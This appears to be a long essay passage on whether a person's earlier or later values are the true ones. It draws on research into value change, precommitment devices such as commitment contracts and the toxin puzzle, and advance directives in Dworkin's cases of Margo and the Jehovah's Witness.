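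Calling the older man literally another person goes too far. Kristinsson points out that losing a characteristic can make someone a different sort of person without ending his existence. He remembers signing the document, still owes his old debts and is still married to the same woman. If the older man were someone else, the young man would have been giving away another person's inheritance.

He might be mistaken instead, and so might his younger self. A defender of calm reflection would ask what each would conclude with full information. If learning the truth about the moneylenders would bring them to the same view, they share a true value, and at least one of them is wrong about what it requires. If they would still disagree after honest and informed reflection, neither is mistaken about his own values, and his true values have changed. Someone who infers values from choices reaches this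 conclusion more directly, because on that view a change of values is just a different pattern of choices over many years.

The young man called his later self "corrupted", and many readers are inclined to agree. We can test this by reversing the politics. Imagine a young heir who believes peasants are born to serve. Worried that he will become soft-hearted, he signs a document that will keep the estate intact and makes his wife promise to ignore his later self. At 50 he begs her to let him give the land away. Few people would call this older man corrupted, although he broke with his earlier ideals just as completely. If we call the socialist corrupted, our reason should be how he changed, such as through the influence of the police or good dinners, rather than a preference for his earlier politics.

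### Choosing before you know

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that the young man could judge his later self at all. Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Having a child often does both. Paul argues that a person can't rationally choose such an experience by imagining whether she would enjoy it, because she can't imagine it well enough and doesn't know what she will want afterwards. Her example is someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

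Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This is reasonable advice for a couple wondering whether to have children, but less convincing for the nobleman. At 25 he may not know what it is like to watch a son grow up on the family's land, but he can learn quite a lot from landowners he knows, and he doesn't need to have been greedy to decide that he would rather not become greedy.

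In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew turns the advice to consider one's other selves into a calculation. He proposes that people give a weight to the values of each past, present and future self and choose the option with the highest weighted total. In this invented example, the nobleman scores three options out of ten at ages 18, 25 and 50. His scores as a cadet of 18 get 10% of the weight, his scores at 25, when he has to choose, get 50%, and his scores at 50 get 40%.

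| | At 18 | At 25 | At 50 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all the land away | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Give half away | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Keep it all | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |

Giving half away wins, though it isn't his first choice at any age. But if the man at 25 gives himself 70% of the weight and his older self 20%, giving everything away wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Pettigrew gives people some freedom to set these weights, so his method can organise the decision without settling it.

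One objection is that the method needs a common scale. Suppose the older man feels everything twice as strongly, so his marks should be 2, 12 and 20. With the original weights, keeping all the land now narrowly beats giving half away, by 8.9 to 8.8. We can't ask the two men to compare the strength of their feelings, since they never meet. Schelling had the same trouble comparing Ahab's hour of pain with the rest of his life.

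The nobleman also has to decide whether to give his older self's judgement 40% of the weight, and he can't do that sensibly without some idea of what kind of change to expect. If he expects to learn something about farming, perhaps he should give that judgement more. If he expects the police to break his spirit, it is hard to see why he should give it any weight.

### How much values move

Psychologists have measured how often people's values change, mostly with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's work. Schwartz identified ten types of value and arranged them in four groups: self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), self-enhancement (the pursuit of power and achievement), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and openness to change (independence, excitement and pleasure).

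Researchers who follow the same people over time can report two kinds of stability. Suppose three friends rate how important tradition is to them at 25 and again at 50.

| | At 25 | At 50, if all three rise | At 50, if Anna and Vera swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Boris | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Vera | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If all three people's ratings rise together, the average changes but their order doesn't. If Anna and Vera swap ratings, the average stays at 3 even though two of the three people have changed a great deal. Psychologists measure stability of rank by correlating the earlier and later ratings. Neither measure shows whether Anna puts tradition above adventure, which is closer to what people mean when they ask about her true values.

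Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable, except for conservation values among women, which became less stable after 50. Yet Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, report that the New Zealanders' average ratings fell in all four groups of values. The same things may still have mattered most to people who rated everything lower, since they may only have used the scale less generously the second time.

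*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 19 publications covering 25 groups of adults. It found moderate to high rank-order stability, even among people going through potentially life-changing events. Average scores changed a little, but rarely in the way theories predicted. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, a smaller study by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, followed people who were 20 to 28 at the start. It found an average correlation of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so young adults' values seem to become more stable as they get older.

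Some of the apparent change is only inconsistent answering. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 between answers given six weeks apart, and 0.56 between answers given one to two years apart. If people's values hardly change in six weeks, dividing 0.56 by 0.75 estimates the correlation a perfect questionnaire would give over the longer interval, which is also about 0.75. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of people. It suggests that most people stay near their place in the order, but that some do move.

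Changes that are small over three years can add up. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used 18 years of answers from 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers, and 26 years of answers from 19,566 people in the general population. All four groups of values changed up to the age of 40. As people aged, they gave more importance to conservation and self-transcendence, and less to self-enhancement. So if the nobleman were typical, he would become more attached to order and tradition without caring less about the peasants.

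However, "conservation" covers rather different things in the two German studies. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, while the general population rated a happy partnership and having children. Someone in the second group who started to want a family would count as more attached to conservation, whatever her political views.

It is also unclear how long people's values keep changing. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found change mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same survey but included people who had missed some rounds, which gave them 10,860 adults. They found that change continued into late adulthood. They worried that people who answer every round may have unusually strong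 social values.

### War, terror and lockdown

Frightening events can change people's values much faster, though often only for a while. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* summarises earlier research on this. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis gave more importance to tradition, power and security, and less to benevolence and independence. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to their earlier level.

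Braender and Andersen (2013) questioned soldiers from two companies before and after a tour of duty in Afghanistan. The soldiers came back with less compassion and more commitment to the public interest, but their willingness to sacrifice themselves did not change systematically. This is hard to describe as simply gaining or losing values. A soldier may have become less compassionate because he was worn down, or because he had learned what his job required.

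The pandemic allowed researchers to compare people's values before and during a crisis. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) followed a group of Australians whose values had been stable for the previous three years. The researchers surveyed 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 at the end of the year. Conservation values became more important during the pandemic, and self-transcendence had declined by the end of the year. The changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic. In a summary for general readers, Daniel and colleagues say the changes were quick but lingered. The pandemic hadn't ended, however, so they couldn't yet tell whether the changes would outlast it.

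Elsewhere, some changes faded while the restrictions were still in force. According to *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Polish adults placed more value on security and caring for others two weeks into their first lockdown. After four weeks these increases had shrunk, but a greater concern for following rules remained. Potocan and Nedelko (2023) found in *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* that all four groups of values fell among 85 Slovenian business students during lockdown and moved back towards their earlier levels afterwards. The sample is small, but it is one of the few that researchers questioned again after the crisis.

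### Do people expect to change?

The nobleman was unusual in foreseeing that he might change. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than others of a similar age expected. The psychologists called this the **end of history illusion**, because people seem to think they have only just become who they will always be. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

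Critics have questioned whether this is an illusion about the future, since people may instead exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared people's memories of personality change with the change a survey had measured over ten years and found no sign of exaggeration, but they had no such check for values.

Another objection is that a sensible forecast can look like a failure to expect change. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 and thinks that in ten years she will rate it at either 3 or 7, with equal probability. Her best single guess is 5. Someone comparing her two answers would conclude that she expects no change, even though she is certain her rating will move by two points. This objection can't explain why people would pay so much for the future concert, but those prices measure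 taste in music, not what people consider important.

Later work supports the general idea that people underestimate change, though more for personality than for values. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), people rated how much various characteristics change over a lifetime and placed most of the main personality traits among the most stable. Foad et al. asked people about their values at different times of life. The values people expected to hold in the future helped to predict what they intended to do, even after accounting for their present values, as we would expect if some of them were aspiring to new values rather than just forecasting them.

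### Values that change with a current

If the result were all that mattered, it would make no difference whether the nobleman changed through raising children or through a stroke. Deep brain stimulation offers a way to test whether the cause matters too. Surgeons implant electrodes that send a current into a small part of the brain. The procedure is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and researchers are trying it for depression and anorexia. Most Parkinson's patients do well, but a few become much more impulsive or develop tastes they have only while the current is on.

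A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease began to demand sex from his partner after this treatment. Once satisfied, he returned to his normal self each time and had to face that he couldn't control urges he didn't want. His values hadn't changed, so he could decide whether relief from his symptoms was worth the urges. Cases are harder to judge when a patient has the same urges and approves of them, or becomes apathetic and wants to continue the treatment because she no longer minds being apathetic. The treatment may have changed the values she uses to assess it.

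Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill argue that we can ask how far a person's true self is expressed at a given moment without looking at her past. A woman who has had obsessive compulsive disorder for most of her life may be more herself without it, even though it dominated her history. This is convincing in her case, but she presumably never approved of the disorder. Their approach helps less with the apathetic patient, whose present values are in doubt, because we have nothing else at that moment to judge them by.

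The philosopher Laura Ekstrom argues that a person's true self depends on which of their attitudes support one another. We can extend this to change over time by asking whether a new value makes sense given something the person cared about throughout. In *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts show Scrooge that he will die alone and despised, which changes him only because he already minded dying that way. People can eventually replace most of their values like this, one at a time, while relying on the values they still hold. A patient with anorexia who wants to stop wishing to be thin can also make sense of losing that wish, even if a brain electrode removes it.

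By this standard, a value's origin matters, but a physical cause doesn't by itself disqualify the value. Ageing and illness also affect people without giving them reasons, and some people who take antidepressants say the drug helped them find their true selves. The trouble with the standard is that, given enough time, a person can build a coherent life around almost anything. Someone who has had anorexia for decades may have arranged her work, friendships and opinions to fit it. The nobleman may have done the same with a caution he learned from the police.

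Doctors can at least turn a stimulator off and ask the patient again. If she holds the new value with the current on or off, and can explain it, the value is now hers, even if the electrode started the change. A value that disappears whenever the current stops may still be hers. A depressed woman may care about her friends only while the stimulator is on, and that wouldn't make her indifference more authentic. A better test is to ask her, once with the current on and once with it off, which way she would rather be. If she gives the same answer both times, we have good reason to accept it. If she prefers whichever state she is in, we can't learn which values are her true ones by switching the current again.

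## What precommitment can do and what it can prove

Suppose the depressed woman with the brain stimulator does prefer whichever state she is in. On a day when the current is on and she cares about her friends, she asks her doctor to lock the controls so that she can't switch it off later. If he agrees, her treatment will follow that preference from then on. But on a day when she was indifferent to everyone, she could just as well have asked him to lock the current off. The lock can enforce either preference, so it doesn't show which one he ought to help. Multifoliaterose nevertheless offered his willingness to push a button as a sign of what he truly valued.

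### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and they do so when he begs.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster made Ulysses having himself tied to the mast the best-known example of precommitment. On his account, people bind themselves when they act now to make a certain choice more likely later, and do so by changing something outside themselves. A firm decision to sit still would not have counted.

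Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) had already used Ulysses' instructions as an epigraph. Strotz imagined a man who plans his spending for years ahead and correctly predicts everything he will earn and want. He showed that the man, if free to reconsider, generally won't keep to the plan unless he discounts the future at a constant rate. The man's plan can change when a pleasure counts for less simply because it is far away. If he looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the date will matter as much to him in August as in March. But if he cares little about it in March only because it is six months off, he will care more as it approaches.

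Strotz called a man a spendthrift if he never notices that he abandons his plans, and so keeps doing it. A man who does notice can precommit, or he can do what Strotz called consistent planning, which is to choose the best plan among those he will actually carry out. Strotz thought people often pay to bind themselves, for example by joining savings clubs that offer poor interest. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he said he could use the interest.

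### Six now or ten later

Suppose a woman values any delayed reward at half its full value, however long the delay. She can have a reward of 6 at one date or 10 at a later date.

| | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well before either date | 3 | 5 |
| At the first date | 6 | 5 |

In advance she prefers to wait for the 10, but at the first date she takes the 6. This is a **preference reversal**, which means preferring one option in advance and the other at the moment of choice. If she foresees it, she expects to get the 6, which is worth 3 to her now, instead of the 10, which is worth 5. Binding herself to wait is therefore worth up to 2. If nobody offers her a way to bind herself, she should at least not book a holiday that depends on getting the 10.

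We can't tell from these amounts which preference is the true one. Once she has bound herself and the first date arrives, she would pay up to 1 to get free. She offered more than that to bind herself, but which offer is higher depends on the size of the rewards. If the smaller reward were 8, she would value the two at 4 and 5 in advance, and at 8 and 5 at the first date. She would then pay only up to 1 to bind herself and up to 3 to escape. Comparing offers might fairly settle a dispute between two people, but it wouldn't show which of them was right.

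Comparing the rewards only by size, 10 against 6, favours the woman's earlier preference, because anyone who ignores the delay ranks them as she does from a distance. Strotz saw this difficulty. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable. His practical suggestion was to trust Mr Smith to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, as long as the arrangement doesn't begin for a couple of years. Strotz was more worried about people who bind themselves to a later burden in return for an immediate pleasure, such as a man who sells himself into bondage.

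As in Ainslie's example, the reversal doesn't show that her values changed, because she discounts delayed rewards by half throughout. Such a conflict is supposed to be a failure of rationality, but a philosopher's blog post, *Time consistency and stationarity*, expresses some doubt about this. According to the economist Shefrin (2025), even when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time.

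### Rules and resolutions

Some people wait for the larger, later reward without precommitting. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) criticized economists who wrote about precommitment, including Strotz, for not dealing directly with self-control.

George Ainslie, who described a person as a population of competing interests, thought people control themselves largely through personal rules. Someone with a rule treats today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the woman will face the same choice again in a few months. If she takes the 6 today and expects to do the same next time, the two rewards are worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her now. If she waits both times, they are worth 5 + 5 = 10. So she prefers waiting even when she could have the 6 immediately, much as Joe preferred 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake.

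But she could also take the 6 today and wait next time, which is worth 6 + 5 = 11. Making an exception "just this once" is better than keeping the rule if she believes she won't make another. A smoker who makes an exception for a wedding may soon decide that a birthday is a similar occasion. Ainslie also warned that people can become rigid by guarding their rules too anxiously. For example, a woman who has stopped overspending may find that she can't enjoy buying a present.

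In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton put more emphasis on not reopening the question. He described a resolution as an intention that a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. In his view, she is weak-willed if she gives it up too easily, even if she has come to believe that giving it up is best. This fits the smoker who arrives at the party and sincerely concludes that one cigarette is harmless. Holton thought it could be rational for her not to reconsider, because temptation is likely to distort her judgement there.

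She should still reconsider when something relevant has changed. A man who resolved to run every morning shouldn't run on a broken ankle. It is harder to say what multifoliaterose should do if he resolves to refuse a heart and then falls ill. He should keep the resolution if his fear is only a temptation, but he has good reason to reconsider if he has learned for the first time what he would be giving up.

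Edward McClennen went further in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the source of the resolute choice that DesRoches recommended to Joe. A resolute person carries out a plan because she adopted it. In the example, she gets the 10 without paying for ropes. The obvious objection is that when the first date comes, she will have no clear reason to pass up a 6 for something worth 5. McClennen replied that people who always decide afresh do worse by their own standards than people who can stick to a plan. That gives her a reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't show that she can become resolute just by deciding to.

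### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will show whether you intend to drink it. If you do, he will pay you tomorrow morning, before you would drink, and you may keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not use outside constraints, such as a bet you would lose by not drinking.

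By the afternoon you will have been paid or not, so you will have no reason to make yourself ill. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't intend things at will, because our intentions depend on the reasons we expect to have for acting. David Gauthier disagreed. He thought a rational person could adopt the plan, because her life will go better for having adopted it, and then carry it out. I find Kavka more convincing, since it is hard to imagine drinking after you have already been paid.

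The toxin puzzle limits what multifoliaterose could do without a button. Unlike the person in the puzzle, he would have a reason to follow through when the day came, because the charity could use the money to save lives. He can therefore resolve to refuse the heart if he expects to still care enough about those lives. But he admitted that he might very well accept it. The more likely he thinks he is to accept, the less sincerely he can intend to refuse, and the more he needs something outside himself to bind him. By asking for a button, he partly admits that he doesn't expect his concern for strangers to be strong enough, which is close to what his critic had been telling him.

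### Why so few people sign up

People can already use something like the button for more ordinary purposes. On the website stickK, they sign commitment contracts that stake money on reaching a goal. Bryan Caplan has argued that most people who say they want to stop drinking or procrastinating don't really want to, because if they did, they would sign up for stickK, and few people do.

Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect a different part of the mind to be in charge when someone decides whether to use stickK. If a man puts off everything unpleasant, he will presumably put off signing up too. That is a fair answer if the contract would start today, but in the example of the 6 and the 10, the woman is willing to wait as long as both rewards are far away. People should therefore find it easier to commit to a sacrifice next month than to make one today, so Caplan can reasonably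 ask why more of them don't commit.

Strotz was also puzzled that people didn't bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. People don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. Suppose an emergency could make the early reward worth 20 to the woman instead of 6, perhaps because she would need it for the rent. From a distance, she would value that 20 at 10.

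| Chance of an emergency | Value of staying free | Value of binding herself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 | 5 |

If the chance of an emergency is 30%, she turns the contract down. She still wishes she would wait whenever there is no emergency, so her refusal doesn't show that she is content with how she behaves.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about exercise. In one simple version of their model, people who expect to discount delayed benefits by no more than a fifth shouldn't want any commitment contract if there is at least a 20% chance that a visit to the gym won't be worth the trouble. On that reasoning, we should be more surprised when many people sign a contract than when few do.

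### What happens to those who sign

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in the Philippines in which smokers could open a savings account that returned their money only if they passed a urine test after six months. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account took it. But smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points. Those who accepted had no deposit at stake by the second test, so some of them seem to have stood by what they had wanted when they signed. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan is president of stickK and that Zinman is on its research advisory board.

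These results are hard to reconcile with Caplan's view. The smokers who signed wanted to quit, at least when they signed, and risked their own money on it. The 89% who didn't sign may have been content to smoke, but they may also have doubted that they would pass the test, or needed the cash.

People can also sign a contract that makes them worse off. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied bank customers in the Philippines who could commit to saving in regular instalments and choose their own penalty for falling behind. The offer increased savings, but 55% of the people who signed defaulted. John's best explanation was that they had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. Customers who seemed to understand their own lack of self-control were less likely to sign, perhaps because they saw that the contract was too weak for them. If so, Caplan would mistake the most self-aware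 people in the study for people who didn't want to save.

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people who sign contracts know themselves well. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a series of choices between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. A member who chose the conditional money gained nothing except a reason to exercise. 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16.

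The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the target, though it is hard to see why many gym members would want to be paid only for staying away. According to a later summary by Carrera and colleagues, about half of the people who took contracts to exercise more also took contracts to exercise less. They probably misjudged what the contracts were worth or felt some pressure to say yes.

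Members who learned how often they had really been to the gym, and that people there tended to overestimate their attendance, became less interested in the contracts to exercise more. We would expect the opposite if people signed because they understood their weaknesses. The researchers estimated that those who signed lost $8 to $19 each on average, after counting the benefits of the extra exercise. Some missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going for weeks and then had to cram in visits at the end.

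Members who were randomly assigned a contract paying $80 only if they made 12 visits made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks than they otherwise would have. But other contracts have had little effect. *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* describes a trial in which 53% of pupils took part when the school enrolled them automatically, compared with 36% when they had to opt in, but taking part did not affect their behaviour. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults*, a systematic review, found three studies that compared making a commitment against minimal contact and reported on physical activity. Two found no increase in activity in the first few months, and the third found that people who made commitments kept up their exercise better.

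Even when a commitment device works, its effect may not last after it ends. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* followed gym members who had been in a lottery whose winners could collect the prize only if they had met their exercise goal. The lotteries helped while they ran but then lost most of their effect. The researchers compared this to stopping a drug.

People may also precommit without expecting a struggle. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, volunteers could give up the easy option in advance so that they would work or wait for a larger reward. They did so often, and it helped. But a computer model in which they precommitted to increase their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they precommitted because they feared their willpower would fail.

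A better way to find out whether people want to change is to ask what they would pay for an incentive to do so. Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym 8 times next month. An extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for it, the other $2 presumably reflects how much she values the motivation to go. Carrera and colleagues used this method with the same gym members and found that, on average, they valued getting themselves to go at $1.78 to $3.00 per visit. Many seem to have wanted to exercise more than they expected to, whether or not they signed a contract. They also underestimated how much they favored the present, behaving as if a delayed benefit was worth 55% of an immediate one but expecting to behave as if it was worth 84%.

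### When a change of mind proves nothing

In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week in advance. About half chose something healthy. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about a fifth chose something healthy. Economists often cite this as a typical preference reversal.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people who never give in to temptation could have produced the same figures. Suppose each of 100 people has a 20% chance of having overeaten by the day of the snack. Someone who has overeaten wants something light, so the healthy snack is better for her by 5 points. For anyone else, the unhealthy snack is better by 1 point. A person ordering in advance, before she knows how she will feel, should choose the healthy snack, because a 20% chance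 of gaining 5 points outweighs an 80% chance of losing 1.

Suppose that 38 of the 100 can't tell in advance whether they will have overeaten, and the other 62 can. All 38 order the healthy snack, and so do about 12 of the 62, who know they will have overeaten, for a total of about 50. On the day, only 20 of the 100 have overeaten, so about 30 people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. They switch because they have learned how hungry they are, and their values are the same as they were a week earlier.

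Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. In a choice between two things, a change of mind rules out consistent preferences only if people who prefer one in advance always prefer the other when the time comes. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment with this result. Knowing who signed a commitment contract doesn't solve the problem either.

They also found signs that whether people change their minds depends heavily on the occasion. In one food study, people's tendency to switch to less healthy food on one occasion was only weakly related to their tendency to do so on another. Stable differences between people explained 4% to 11% of the variation. So if the smoker gives in on Friday, her sister has only weak evidence that she tends to give in.

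Researchers can learn more from the prices people put on their options than from their choices alone. Suppose people would pay an average of $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, a fifth of them would pay $5 for the healthy snack and the rest would pay $1 to avoid it, so the average falls to 20 cents in its favour. If people had correctly allowed in advance for how hungry they might be, the average shouldn't have fallen when they found out. This assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a hungry person as to a full one. In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky again conclude that researchers can identify inconsistency when people can put a price on their options. They also doubt it is a coincidence that most reversals in experiments are towards immediate pleasures.

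Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, not that the apple she ordered a week earlier reflected her true values better than the chocolate she asked for on the day.

### A pledge without a penalty

The Giving What We Can pledge is probably the commitment closest to what multifoliaterose had in mind. Members of the organisation, which was founded in Oxford in 2009, promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. The pledge has no legal force, and members who break it risk at most some self-respect and their friends' good opinion.

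Early estimates from the organisation suggested that roughly 5% or 6% of members left or stopped replying each year. At a steady 5%, about 60% would still be in touch after ten years and about 20% after thirty. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people keep the promise, because members who stop replying may still give, and some who stay in touch may give less than they promised. People who join are also unusually generous to begin with, so we can't credit the pledge with everything they donate.

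The weakness of the pledge makes it more informative in one way. A member who keeps it for ten years could have stopped at any time, so each year's donation is a new choice to make a real sacrifice. If she had signed a contract that took the money from her salary automatically, her later donations would show very little about what she wanted by then. Similarly, Ulysses was tied to the mast, so his staying on the ship showed the sailors nothing about what he now wanted, though his begging showed quite a lot. If multifoliaterose pushed the button and later went without the heart, his doctor couldn't count that as a second choice in favour of the strangers.

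### The button as an argument

Pushing the button would show what multifoliaterose wanted when he pushed it. Pushing it in secret would also answer the suspicion that he only wanted to look generous, which a forum post can't do.

The critic objected that a person can bind himself to act on a mistake. A button puts a person's opinion of himself into effect but doesn't make it more accurate. For example, Mark, who believes he is a writer but spends his weekends making furniture, could rent a cabin with a desk and no tools and have a friend drive him there every Friday. He would be sincere and would have spent a lot of money, but he would be miserable, and his friends would still be right that he loves woodworking.

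The best reply is that giving something up to bind oneself is also a choice. People who distrust professed values usually look to sacrifices rather than words for evidence of what a person cares about. By that standard, they have to count the cabin and the button as evidence too. Mark's friends can still say that years at the workbench outweigh one lease. But nobody can accept the patient's request for a heart as a revealed preference and dismiss the button as mere talk, because both are choices.

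The strength of this evidence depends on how much a person gives up by pushing the button. A healthy man of 30 may have one chance in a thousand of ever needing a new heart. When he pushes the button, he gives up a thousandth of what a dying man gives up by refusing one, and he gets a clear conscience immediately. This is uncomfortably close to the bargains that worried Strotz, in which people take a pleasure now and accept a loss later. Pushing the button would be stronger evidence if he had to pay several thousand pounds to have it installed, and far stronger if he were already on the waiting list.

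The other side can use the same reply. A dying man who had pushed the button might offer everything he owned to undo it, which would also be a costly choice. We would then be comparing an earlier self's offer with a later self's, as with the 6 and the 10.

To answer the charge of ignorance, multifoliaterose would need to push the button after learning what the illness was like. Suppose he nearly dies of heart failure, recovers without a transplant, and learns that his heart may fail again. If he pushes the button now, his critic can hardly say he has never faced the danger. He may have forgotten some of the fear, as the women questioned a month after giving birth may have forgotten some of the pain, but he remembers far more of it than anyone else in the argument. If he no longer wants to push it, either he was wrong about himself when he posted on the forum or the illness has changed what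 he cares about.

The button is easier to defend in the torture case. The man who accepts 50 more years of torture in return for a short rest will probably regret it in every later state, including under torture, so the button protects him from a choice that hardly any of his later selves would support. But in the transplant case, the dying man may accept the heart, recover, and be calmly glad of it for the next 20 years.

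## When others must enforce the earlier wish

If multifoliaterose pushed the button and later begged for a heart transplant, a doctor would have to withhold the operation from a frightened man because of what he had wanted when he was well. Doctors and courts already make decisions like this, often because a patient has left an **advance directive**, a written instruction about future treatment made while the patient was competent to decide.

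In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Agnieszka Jaworska describes the usual legal approach. Competent patients decide for themselves. When a patient is no longer competent, doctors follow her advance directive. If she left none, whoever decides for her tries to work out what she would have chosen, and considers what would generally be good for her only if they know too little about her values. This approach suits patients who are permanently unconscious, because they have no new wishes that could conflict with the old ones. It is much harder to apply to a patient who is awake and wants something else.

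### The Jehovah's Witness who pleads for blood

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1986) imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, which his faith forbids, even if he later asks for one out of weakness. When he is about to die without a transfusion, he pleads for one. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day. By the same rule, a woman in labour can have the anaesthetic she had planned to avoid if she asks for it.

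Now suppose the accident that made the man need blood also left him deranged, and he asks for the transfusion in that state. Dworkin thinks the doctors should refuse if the man would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered his senses. The man may want the blood just as much in both cases, but Dworkin thinks only someone still in charge of his own life can cancel his earlier decision.

This follows from Dworkin's view of why we should respect people's decisions. He argues that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. Anyone with the general capacity to do this may decide for himself, even if he sometimes fails to live up to those values. Dworkin objects to the common answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people act against what they take to be their interests. Many smokers wish they didn't smoke, and a patient may refuse treatment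 because he thinks others need it more, which is very close to what multifoliaterose had in mind.

On this view, multifoliaterose's doctor should give him the heart as long as he is competent, even if his plea comes from fear or weakness of will. The rule is less comfortable in Ahab's case, because he understood what the iron was for and so would have been entitled to refuse it. It also depends heavily on who counts as competent, and doctors who disapprove of a request may be too quick to decide that fear has made the patient incompetent.

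### Margo's pneumonia

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names, yet he thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* discusses whether doctors should give her antibiotics if she then catches pneumonia.

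Dworkin would withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes **experiential interests**, which are in having good experiences, from **critical interests**, which are in having what one cares about become or remain real. Someone who used to enjoy dolls has no interest in playing with them once the enjoyment has gone. But if a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, Dworkin thinks Margo still has a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia, although she no longer understands that interest. He also thinks following her directive respects her autonomy, because she can't control the shape of her whole life unless she can decide what happens once she is incompetent.

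Dworkin had admitted in 1986 that this argument has austere consequences. Many people would be outraged if doctors let a patient die while she was pleading to live. He accepted that we might be unable to refuse her, or might have other good reasons to treat her, but said that treating her would still violate her autonomy. He also required the patient to have actually made a decision. If a man's relatives say that he loved sport and would hate to live like this, they may be right about what would suit him, but he never decided to refuse treatment.

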